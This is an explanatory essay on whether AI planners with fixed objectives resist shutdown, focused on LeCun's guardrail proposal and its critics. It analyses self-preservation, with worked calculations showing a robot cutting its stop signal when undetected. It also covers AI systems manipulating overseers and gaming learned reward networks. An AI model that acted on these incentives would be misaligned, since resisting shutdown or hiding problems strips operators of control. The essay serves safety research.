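# Shutdown and correction of AI planners with fixed objectives

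## How a cost-minimising planner acts, and what shutdown asks of it

A cost-minimising planner is an AI system that chooses its actions by search. It predicts the outcomes of many sequences of actions, gives each outcome a numerical cost, and starts on the sequence with the lowest total. Control engineers have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s. Yann LeCun, a New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build far more general AI on the same principle. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion for this in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

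LeCun argues that hardwired "guardrail" costs would make a cost-minimising planner controllable by construction. Shutdown is a good test of this claim because stopping is about the simplest thing a human could ask of a machine. The planner obeys an order only if obeying has the lowest cost of all its options, which include keeping the order from arriving and provoking it. A cost meant to secure obedience might therefore lead the planner to block the stop order or to provoke it. The dispute is over when that happens and what, if anything, prevents it.

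### The planning loop

A learned component called the world model makes the predictions. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation published by LeCun and Manyika, LeCun describes it as a causal model that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state. Given that next state and a second action, the model returns the state after that, so a chain of calls can simulate a whole plan before the machine moves.

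*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the full cycle. A perception module estimates the current state from sensor readings. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module scores those states and adds up the scores. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and these steps repeat until the actor settles on a low-cost plan. The actor can use gradient descent if the cost varies smoothly with the actions, and dynamic programming or tree search if the choices are discrete. The machine carries out only the first action, or the first few, then takes new sensor readings and plans again. It also stores the states and costs for later training.

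A robot on its way to a storeroom plans the whole route, takes one step, sees that a door ahead is shut, and plans again from where it is. Nobody has to write it a rule for shut doors. Control engineers call this model predictive control with a receding horizon. The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which the planner predicts and counts costs.

In symbols, the planner looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimise

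J = Σₜ [ C(sₜ) + w · G(sₜ) ],  with t running from 1 to T and sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

Here s₀ is the current state, Pred is the world model and T is the horizon. C is the task cost, which measures distance from the assigned goal. G is the guardrail cost, a hardwired penalty meant to keep behaviour safe, and w is its weight. LeCun often calls cost "energy"; economists and many AI theorists use utility, which is cost with the sign reversed.

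*Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun's 2024 lecture slides, gives a slightly more specific version, in which the guardrail costs apply to every state along the predicted path and the task cost applies only to the final state. This amounts to setting C to zero until t reaches T. A plan can therefore incur guardrail costs along the way even if its final state is good. Because the planner minimises the sum of both costs, it will accept a plan that incurs a guardrail cost if the plan reduces the task cost by more than that amount.

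The formula assumes one predicted future for each plan. In practice, a world model has to allow for several, and LeCun notes in his 2022 paper that prediction is especially hard when the world contains other intelligent agents. A human with a stop button is such an agent. The slides allow planning for either the average case or the worst case. In the average case, the planner weights the cost of each possible future by its probability and minimises the expected cost. Most of the theory of shutdown assumes this kind of planner.

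Simple planners of this type exist. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained world models on images of two toy environments: a square room divided by a wall with a door in it, and small random mazes. The planner repeatedly minimised the distance between the predicted state and the goal state, both in the model's own learned representation. The best variant reached the goal in 96% of the wall trials when the dot it steered could take large steps, in 71% when the steps were small, and in 63% of the mazes. No human in these environments can order a stop, and the dot has no way of interfering with such an order. The shutdown question is what would happen if the same loop ran with a much better world model and many more possible actions.

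### The cost module

In the 2022 architecture, one of the two parts of the cost is the intrinsic cost, which is hardwired and computes the immediate badness of a state. For a robot, LeCun's examples include excessive force on the limbs, dangerous heat and low battery, as well as drives to stand up, explore or seek human company. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints, which is where a penalty for continuing to run after a stop order would most naturally belong. The later slides present guardrails as a separate set of immutable terms beside the task objective. Guardrails don't correspond exactly to intrinsic costs, because the 2022 paper treats curiosity as an intrinsic cost and it would not normally be called a guardrail.

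The second part, the critic, is trainable. It estimates how much intrinsic cost lies further ahead, so that the planner need not simulate every step of a long future. The system stores each state in memory with its time and intrinsic cost. Later, the critic predicts the intrinsic cost some steps after a stored state, and training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the cost stored for that later time. Destrade and colleagues built something similar into their representation, training it so that the distance between a state and the goal approximates the number of steps remaining, with distant steps discounted.

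So the planner can account for costs beyond the steps it simulates. If certain states tend to come before high costs, a well-trained critic will score those states as bad even when the costs fall after the last simulated step. A short horizon may therefore not keep a planner from reacting to the prospect of shutdown.

LeCun's design also has a fast mode, in which a trained policy goes straight from the perceived state to an action without searching. One way to train this policy is to have it reproduce the plans that the search finds. It would then also reproduce the search's response to stop orders.

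### What "fixed" means

A planner has a fixed inference-time objective if someone sets its cost function before it acts and nothing it observes while acting revises that function. Observations still update the planner's estimate of where it is, may improve its world model, and can be used to retrain the critic, which learns to predict an intrinsic cost that doesn't change. If the robot finds a door shut, it revises its forecast of how long each route will take, but its cost function assigns the same cost as before to arriving without the item.

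A planner with a fixed cost function can still respond to a stop order. The order is part of the state of the world, so a designer can write one fixed function that assigns no cost to moving before an order and a very high cost to moving after one. But the planner cannot treat the order as evidence that its cost function was wrong and correct the function.

An objective counts as fixed if it doesn't change while the planner is acting on it. Operators may still give the planner a new goal for each task, and the 2022 architecture includes a module for this, the configurator, which sets up the other modules for the task at hand. In the slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the configurator also sets subgoals.

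LeCun's 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, closed to learning and to external modification, so that behaviour cannot drift. Yet it also defines the intrinsic cost as a weighted sum of submodules, and lets the configurator adjust the weights to focus on different subgoals at different times. An immutable guardrail term with a weight of zero would have no effect. The guardrail is fixed in the sense that matters for shutdown only if its weight is fixed too, and the discussion of fixed objectives below assumes that it is.

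### Shutdown, correction and the five criteria

A stop order is a signal from a human telling the planner to shut down, which the planner may be able to obey, ignore or block. Correction is a change that humans make to the planner's cost function, after which the planner keeps running. In today's software, shutdown usually leads to correction, as engineers stop the program, fix it and start it again. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call shutting a system down "a brute form of correction" and study it as a small, tractable model of the larger problem.

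They called the property they wanted corrigibility, and the term has stuck. In their usage, a corrigible system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent more narrowly, as one that will not resist attempts by authorised parties to change its goals once it is running.

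For shutdown alone, Soares and his co-authors (Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong) boiled this down to five criteria for the objective. They wrote them in terms of utility; in terms of cost they come to this:

1. If the stop order comes, shutting down must be the cheapest thing to do.
2. The objective must give the planner no reason to prevent the order.
3. It must give the planner no reason to issue the order itself or otherwise cause it.
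4. It must favour building other agents, successors included, only in so far as those agents also obey shutdown.
5. In all other respects the planner should pursue its normal goal.

The fifth criterion excludes trivial solutions, such as a machine that never does anything, which would satisfy the other four. The first criterion requires someone to define safe shutdown, a difficulty the paper sets aside. Standing still is enough for a robot in a corridor, but not for a machine halfway through lowering a crate onto a lorry.

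The second and third criteria concern the planner's incentives, so a planner that would block the order if it could fails the second even if it has no means of doing so. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build such a system, because its safety depends on the designers having closed every route that the search might find. Holtman points out that a self-driving car needs only an emergency switch that its own actuators cannot damage or guard, but a highly capable agent with an internet connection can acquire new actuators, so no switch is safely out of its reach.

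Wiring the stop order straight to the power supply therefore does not fully solve the problem. LeCun distinguishes explicitly programming a behaviour to occur under set conditions from defining an objective and letting the search find the behaviour. He prefers defining an objective, which he considers simpler to engineer and more robust to surprises. A power cut-off is an explicitly programmed behaviour, and once the signal gets through, it secures the first criterion whatever the cost function is. But the planner still chooses its actions before the signal arrives, and the second and third criteria concern those actions.

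The five criteria are better read as a list of known ways to fail than as a complete specification. In one of his later papers, Holtman works out a case in which an agent provably satisfies all five and is still less corrigible than one would like.

### The fetching robot

One small example is enough to compare the proposals. A robot has to fetch an item. The task cost is 0 if it succeeds and 10 if it doesn't. The probability that a human sends a stop order while the robot is on its way is 0.2.

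Before that can happen, the robot can get on with the job and leave the stop signal alone, cut off the signal, or trigger the stop order itself. Each of the last two actions costs 1 in effort. (Charging for effort fits the architecture, since LeCun lists excessive power consumption among a robot's intrinsic costs.) Assume that cutting the signal and triggering the order always work.

| First action | Effort cost | Chance of a stop order |
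|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cut off the signal | 1 | 0 |
| Trigger the order | 1 | 1 |

Next the order either arrives or doesn't, and the robot acts a second time: it stops, or it carries on and finishes. This is the three-step model of Soares and colleagues (act, observe whether someone has pressed the button, act again) with numbers put in. The planner works backwards through it. For each first action a, it finds the cheapest second action in the case with an order and in the case without one, and weights the two results by their chances:

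J(a) = e(a) + p(a) · V(order) + (1 − p(a)) · V(no order),

where e(a) is the effort cost, p(a) is the chance of an order after action a, and each V is the cost of the cheapest second action in that case. The robot takes the first action with the lowest J.

The example assumes that the robot's world model is accurate, that the robot builds no other agents (so the fourth criterion plays no part), and that nobody catches it tampering with the signal. The values 10 and 0 also measure only the errand. If the human sends the order because a child has run into the corridor, the robot's costs don't account for the child unless a designer has included that.

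The remaining quantity is the guardrail, a penalty that designers can add for continuing after a stop order, or a reward for stopping. They can choose its size.

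## The case that hardwired guardrails make a planner controllable

LeCun trusts designers to get such penalties right. He gave his reasons in a 2019 Facebook argument with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several other researchers. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the exchange. Russell claimed that a robot with no goal except fetching coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it an objective with no safeguards.

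### The 2019 replies

LeCun first pointed out that the robot's incentive to survive ends when the coffee arrives. After that, he wrote, "You can turn it off." Stopping the fetching robot before delivery raises its task cost from 0 to 10, so its cost function favors staying on by 10. After delivery, the task cost is 0 whether the robot is on or off, so the cost function no longer favors staying on. This reply works for errands that end, but it doesn't address what the robot does before delivery.

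For the journey itself, LeCun relied on safeguard terms in the objective. He said that leaving them out of a very powerful machine would be "unbelievably stupid". He compared Russell's warning to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but car makers fit brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design, but not that a mistake was likely to threaten humanity's existence.

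He also argued that hardwired objectives drive behaviour much more strongly than instrumental subgoals, which are aims, such as staying switched on, that a machine adopts because they help it achieve its assigned goal. His evidence was that orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, show no drive to dominate. This evidence is thin, because the absence of a drive in an animal reveals little about whether a hardwired objective would outweigh a subgoal in a machine that plans.

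The way a planner weighs costs supports him better. A subgoal has no cost term of its own and matters only as far as it lowers other costs. The fetching robot's errand is worth 10 and the chance of a stop order is 0.2, so escaping the order is worth at most 0.2 × 10, or 2. A hardwired penalty of more than 2 for tampering with the stop signal would outweigh that, and designers can make the penalty as large as they like. But Mallah's objection still applies, because the penalty deters only the kinds of tampering that the designers thought to include.

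Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who co-wrote with LeCun the article that started the thread, added that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the example, this amounts to raising the robot's loss for interfering from 1 to more than 2, so the robot leaves the signal alone. The argument assumes that the robot expects to be caught, so it weakens as the robot gets better at interfering undetected. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

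If the safeguards failed, LeCun thought people could attack the machine's hardware or use a second machine built only to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win every time if it had similar computing power, because he believed specialised machines always beat general ones. He likened these defenders to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only. He still held this view in 2024, when he spoke of "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, took Russell to fear that the defenders would carry weapons and might have faulty objectives of their own. People would also need to be able to stop the defender, so the second machine raises the shutdown problem again.

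LeCun also suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems. His example was the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fake samples and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing only one kind of output. This warning also applies to guardrails, because a planner searches hard for plans that score well on a fixed function.

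### Immutable guardrails, 2022 to 2026

In 2019 the safeguards were "simple terms" that were not tied to any particular machine. LeCun's colloquium slides from April 2022 (LeCun, 2022) fit them into a design as the immutable part of the cost module. His 2024 slides apply guardrails at every level of a hierarchical planner.

His example there is a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level of the planner picks getting to the airport as a subgoal, and a lower level works out how to reach the street and find a taxi. Both levels have guardrails, so a harmful subgoal would have to get past the guardrails of the level that chose it and of every level that carries it out. This answers the worry about instrumental subgoals better than anything LeCun offered in 2019. The answer is weaker at the top level, because a guardrail can't penalise a detail that the prediction leaves out. In his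 conversation with Manyika, LeCun explains that higher levels predict further ahead by leaving out detail.

In the 2024 podcast, LeCun named two guardrails, which were that an AI system should "obey humans" and that it should not obey them if doing so hurts other humans, "within limits". Crest Africa reported that in August 2025, responding to an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, he called for "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simpler rules such as not running people over. He wanted developers to hardwire AI systems so that they can only act towards objectives people give them, subject to guardrails.

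In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he summed up this position by saying that systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The slogan combines three claims: the planner optimises the objective people give it, this objective can include obedience, and people can repair the objective when they get it wrong. A person could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

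### An explicit objective

LeCun's strongest point is that a planner optimises the objective people give it. Developers train a large language model to predict text and then usually adjust its weights using human ratings of its answers. When the model runs, it does not compute a score for how well an answer meets its developers' wishes. Any goals it has are implicit in its weights, and developers mostly have to infer them from what it does. In June 2026 the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 summarised an interview in which LeCun called such training a soft constraint applied after the fact. In his view it makes dangerous outputs rarer but guarantees nothing, and an input unlike the training data can still trigger them.

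A planner computes its cost every time it chooses an action, and engineers can inspect the calculation. If the fetching robot knocks a child over, they can look up the plan it chose, the states it predicted and how much each term added to the cost. If the robot predicted the collision and went ahead, the guardrail's penalty was too small. If it predicted a clear corridor, the world model was wrong. The engineers can then correct the faulty part and rerun the search from the same starting state to see whether the plan changes, which they couldn't do if the goal existed only as a pattern across billions of weights.

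*Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post from outside LeCun's group, argues that a separate hardwired cost module would make a system much easier to interpret. LeCun's design keeps the system's goals and puts them where engineers can read them. Bengio also worries about hidden and implicit goals, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin he describes building predictors that have no goals and using them, in the short term, to monitor AI agents that nobody fully trusts.

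His own view of implicit goals has shifted. In the 2019 thread he found it reassuring that existing systems are trained on an objective and then run without using it, because this left them no way to depart spontaneously from their trained behaviour. By 2026 the absence of an objective at run time had become his main reason for calling language models unsafe. The two positions are compatible if the change was in how people use the models, since an agent that can delete files can do much more harm than a system that labels photographs.

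One of his better-known arguments against language models adds less to the case, partly because it concerns accuracy, and an accurate system can still be hard to stop. In the 2024 slides, he assumes that each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that probability is about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it a few lines later.

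The advantage of an explicit objective is limited even in LeCun's design. When a cost depends on a trained critic or a learned representation, engineers can read the formula without knowing exactly what it measures. The fast mode loses more of this advantage because the machine acts without searching, and its goals are again implicit in a network's weights.

### Obedience as a cost

A cost function can include a term for obedience, but its designers must decide what that term should contain. A rule against running people over refers to positions and speeds, which a world model has to predict anyway. "Submission to humans" requires the planner to work out from sensor readings which humans count, what they have ordered and whether a given action complies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment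 problem* that the design may well lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. The LessWrong post on interpretability likewise calls the specification of the costs a big open question.

LeCun does not appear to have specified a guardrail for shutdown. The closest he has come is "obey humans", which presumably covers an order to stop. But he has not written that rule as a cost, given it a weight or said what counts as having received an order. The rule's exception for harm also makes obedience depend on the robot's own forecast. If the robot predicts that stopping halfway through lowering a crate will injure someone, it should carry on under the exception, which may be the right decision. Whoever writes the cost function must also decide what "within limits" means.

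His accounts also differ on how strictly the planner would observe a guardrail. In the 2024 slides the guardrails are costs that a large enough gain on the task can outweigh. According to 鉅亨網, the planner simulates the candidate plans, throws out every one that breaks a safety constraint, and picks from the rest the one that comes closest to the goal. In symbols, it minimises

Σₜ C(sₜ), subject to G(sₜ) = 0 at every step.

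This version comes closer to justifying LeCun's claim that the system, by construction, cannot break its constraints. A planner that filters its plans never chooses one that it predicts will break a rule, however much the plan would help with the task. It can still break a rule if it fails to predict the violation. And in either version, a rule about how to respond to an order applies only once the order arrives, so it doesn't by itself forbid the robot from blocking the order beforehand.

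### Repairing mistakes

LeCun expects designers to get some guardrails wrong at first. In the 2024 podcast he said that there would be no single solution and no mathematical proof of safety. Systems would sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and engineers would correct it. In the interview that 鉅亨網 summarised, he conceded that the cost function may be badly designed and the world model's predictions inaccurate. But he said that people can debug these faults and verify the system, which they cannot do with a language model's hallucinations.

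LeCun's favourite comparison is with turbojets, which engineers made extremely reliable by refining them over decades, without any general principle of turbojet safety. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes have, but does not accept that they could wipe out humanity. In an exchange with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, he said that if nobody finds a way to make the systems safe, "we won't deploy them". This assumes that people will recognise an unsafe system before they deploy it, and that all of them will hold back.

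The comparison with turbojets is sound for engineering practice, but a turbojet can't predict a mechanic's visit or act to delay it. A planner's world model can include its engineers, and its search can find actions that affect what they see and do. Bengio made the related point in 2019 that more capable agents can more easily exploit a badly written objective and do more damage, which leaves less time to react.

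The need for repair is also hard to reconcile with immutable guardrails. In 2019 LeCun insisted that objective functions must be updatable. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, and noted that engineers can alter a machine's firmware directly, which they can't do to a person. Since 2022 he has called the hardwired costs immutable. The two positions are compatible if engineers make repairs between runs, as they do with today's software, but then every repair begins with a shutdown. Engineers can't repair a planner this way once it has found a way to prevent shutdown, so the guardrail for obedience has to work reasonably well before they have had any chance to correct it.

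LeCun's best answer is that progress will be gradual. He expects people to build machines about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, learn how to put guardrails in them, and work up from there. Engineers can stop a weak planner whatever its cost function contains, so their early mistakes would do little harm. But the method depends on the same guardrails working on a planner that could interfere with its off switch, and good behaviour from a planner too weak to do so can't show that they will.

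The events of 2026 have not changed his mind. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, he said he had "zero concerns" about the year's rogue-agent incidents, which included a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them.

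OpenAI's agents run on language models, so the incidents don't test LeCun's guardrails. His explanation fits his belief that flaws can be repaired, because engineers can fix a leaky sandbox. It fits less well with his belief that safeguard terms are simple to write. If agents that did exactly what people asked still broke into another company's systems, the people who wrote the request had failed to rule that out, and the designers of a planner's guardrails would have to avoid the same omission.

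## The case that a fixed objective gives a reason to resist shutdown

Russell's coffee argument concerns the simplest case, a robot whose cost function leaves out shutdown altogether. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he states it as a small Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell claims that the optimal solution always includes pressing the button.

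Suppose the human acts with probability p and the reward for the coffee is R. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is (1 − p) × R. If it presses the button first, it gets R, which is larger whenever p is above zero. This assumes, as Russell's version does, that pressing the button carries no penalty. With a penalty, the robot would gain from pressing it only if p were large enough to outweigh that penalty.

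### The fetching robot with no guardrail

Interfering adds 1 to the fetching robot's total cost. Suppose its stop signal cuts the power and its cost function contains no guardrail. An order ends the errand, so V(order) is 10. Without an order, the robot finishes the errand, so V(no order) is 0.

| First action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 0 + 0.2 × 10 | 2 |
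| Cut off the signal | 1 + 0 × 10 | 1 |
| Trigger the order | 1 + 1 × 10 | 11 |

The planner cuts off the signal because doing so loses 1 but avoids an expected loss of 2. It has no reason to trigger the order, since that would take effort and prevent it from completing the errand.

The planner's stake in shutdown is the difference in expected cost, by its own cost function, between being stopped and running on. Here it is 10. If interference always works, a planner prevents the stop order whenever

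p × S > e,

where p is the chance of an order, S is the stake and e is the effort of interfering. The fetching robot therefore cuts the signal whenever p is above 0.1. If interfering only lowers the chance of an order from p to q, the left side becomes (p − q) × S. A method that worked half the time would bring the chance down from 0.2 to 0.1, which saves 1 and costs 1, so the robot would gain nothing by it.

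This robot resists shutdown only because stopping would leave the item unfetched. Its cost function has no term for being switched on. If a second robot would take over the errand as soon as the first one stopped, the first robot's stake would be zero and it would do nothing to stay on. If a shutdown would instead end ten such errands, the stake would be 100, and the robot would cut the signal even if the chance of a shutdown order were only 0.02.

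The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take special precautions, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the shutdown part to the claim that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off.

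In the 2008 paper he calls such behaviours tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is compatible with LeCun's answer, since a guardrail is an explicit counteraction.

Russell meant the argument to apply to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective. LeCun replied in 2019 that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine driven by an objective. In 2022 he published his own design. Russell's argument applies better to this design than to the photo classifiers of 2019, because the design uses its objective at run time.

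### How common resistance would be

Besides warning of retaliation, Zador objected that Russell had picked a strange solution and called it optimal. He called the set of scenarios in which killing everyone is optimal "close to a set of measure 0". Russell answered that he had only described the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it. He compared Zador's reply to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador instead compared Russell's solution to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but not a natural choice.

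Russell's decision problem proves that a machine can have a reason to disable people without any drive to dominate them, and Zador's objection doesn't refute this. But Zador was asking how often real machines would face such a problem, and one example can't show that.

His point about retaliation is also weaker against milder forms of resistance, such as cutting a wire, which may be a much less risky way to protect an errand than killing everyone. Suppose people catch the fetching robot tampering with probability r and then switch it off before it finishes. Cutting the signal now costs 1 + 10r, which is still less than 2 if r is below 0.1. Threatening a harsher punishment wouldn't deter the robot, because failing the errand is already the worst outcome in its cost function, so people would have to get better at catching it.

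In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues study how common resistance would be. They fix an environment and ask which actions are optimal across many possible reward functions. In a simplified case, a robot stands at a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other leads to a hall with three rooms, in any of which it can stay for good. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four possible end states (off, and each of the three rooms). A robot that maximises its long-run average reward heads for the state with the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 assignments, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18.

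The theorem generalises this counting. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, swapping rewards between states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. In the paper, "most" reward functions means at least half of these rearrangements. Many environments where an agent can be shut down have the required symmetry, because a switched-off agent has only one future.

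Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s, as the average over reward functions of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the best total reward available from s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move between two states, or stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power.

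The theorem is a good reply to the charge that Russell's solution is a rare exception. It is much weaker evidence about a particular planner, because designers don't pick cost functions at random. If they give the off state the highest reward, shutdown is optimal. LeCun's guardrails are an attempt to write one of these less common functions. The theorem can't show whether he would succeed, but it does suggest that designers who ignore shutdown will more often than not write a function that favours staying on.

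The theorem also assumes a finite environment and an agent that acts optimally. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise their reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the theorem to them. This caution matters less for LeCun's planner than for his design's fast mode, which doesn't search.

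Several philosophers have questioned how much follows from results of this kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that they will, but points out that an agent often can't rank its options by power, and that the results don't predict what it will do in those cases. The results are more useful when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering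 humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that getting from a general interest in self-preservation to resistance that causes an existential catastrophe requires strong extra premises.

These objections limit the conclusion, but they don't change the robot's calculation. Nobody can stop a robot that has cut its stop signal to finish an errand, even if the result is not a catastrophe. A planner takes fairness or the law into account only if its cost function, or something the function depends on, represents them.

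Thorstad's reassurance about badly specified goals is also harder to apply to LeCun's planner, because LeCun wants to hard-code the guardrails. Thorstad argues that future systems may understand instructions well enough to avoid absurd readings of them. When he told GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But he grants that designers could easily get goals badly wrong if they had to formalise and hard-code them.

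### Human override as a cost

Clark's own argument applies to any goal that takes time and that an intervention would set back, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. Let X* be how much of its goal an agent expects to achieve if humans never intervene, v the chance that they do, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X* − d, where d = v × L. If fetching the item is worth 10 and the robot has a 0.2 chance of an intervention that would lose all of that value, it expects 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 8.

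Clark calls this claim "nearly analytic" once he has stated its conditions, the most important of which is that the agent expects no benefit from being corrected. A fixed objective only partly guarantees this condition, because the planner cannot learn from an order that its goal is wrong but may still expect people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal. If the robot's world model predicts that an operator will stop it just short of an open stairwell and then restart it, the chance of being stopped lowers its expected cost, and d is negative. The power cut in the example ends the errand and offers no such benefit. So a fixed objective gives the planner a reason to resist only those interventions that raise its expected cost.

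The argument also avoids an objection by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. Clark reports that Gallow found some bias towards keeping options open, but concluded that we shouldn't think an agent more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival. Clark replies that if a goal needs the agent to keep running, an early shutdown means the agent achieves less of it, whatever the distribution of goals. He concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

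An agent with such an incentive might comply anyway, make itself indispensable, influence the people who can stop it, or take away their ability to do so. Relative to complying, a response gains

q × Δ − c − r × (d′ − d),

where q is the chance that it works, Δ is how much of the discount it recovers, c is its cost, r is the chance that it provokes an intervention, and d′ is the expected loss if it does. For the fetching robot, cutting the signal with no risk of being caught gains 1 × 2 − 1, or 1. With a 10% chance of being caught it gains 0.9 × 2 − 1 − 0.1 × 8, which is zero, the same break-even point as in the retaliation example. Where no response has a positive gain, Clark calls the discount "a regret, not a plan".

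He also argues that giving an agent the goal of human welfare would not protect the off switch. An agent that really has this goal can't achieve it by removing the people it serves, but it can still manage the few who have the power to stop it. Under LeCun's proposal to hardwire empathy, a robot penalized for human distress might avoid hurting an operator and still keep her from noticing anything that would make her press the button. To rule this out, its objective has to include her informed control as an end in itself, and empathy alone may not cover that.

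### The drives in LeCun's architecture

So far the fetching robot's objective has included only an errand and a penalty for effort. LeCun's 2022 design includes several other intrinsic costs, and in 2023 Steven Byrnes argued that some of them would make the machine harder to control. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he singles out hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine penalized for low battery may predict that people won't recharge it, which would give it a reason to persuade them to do so or to secure its own supply. A penalty for pain gives it a reason to prevent people from causing it pain. If it is rewarded for new experiences, it has a reason to escape anyone who might keep it somewhere dull.

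He thinks removing these three terms wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. He also doesn't think treating the machine well would make it cooperative. People repay kindness partly because they have social drives, which the designers would have to build into the machine.

His argument is about human control in general and needs a qualification when applied to shutdown. How pain and hunger affect the machine's reason to stay on depends on how its cost function scores the off state. If that score is zero, a machine that expects damage it can't avoid would lower its cost by shutting down. Curiosity gives the machine a reason to stay on, because it can't have new experiences while it is off.

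LeCun's design includes costs meant to make the machine sociable, for example by rewarding human company and praise and penalizing human pain. The paper gives no code for them, so Byrnes reconstructs a plausible version. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is happy or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

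This network might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drugs flowing. Byrnes claims only that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to arrange this. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the trainable critic has to estimate the long-run cost of plans unlike any the machine has tried. The planner's search makes both problems worse because it favors plans with low estimated costs, whether or not the estimates are right. In one of his examples, the machine discovers that certain textures in a video fool the network, so it plays the video on a loop. If people then want to turn the video off, the machine has a reason to stop them.

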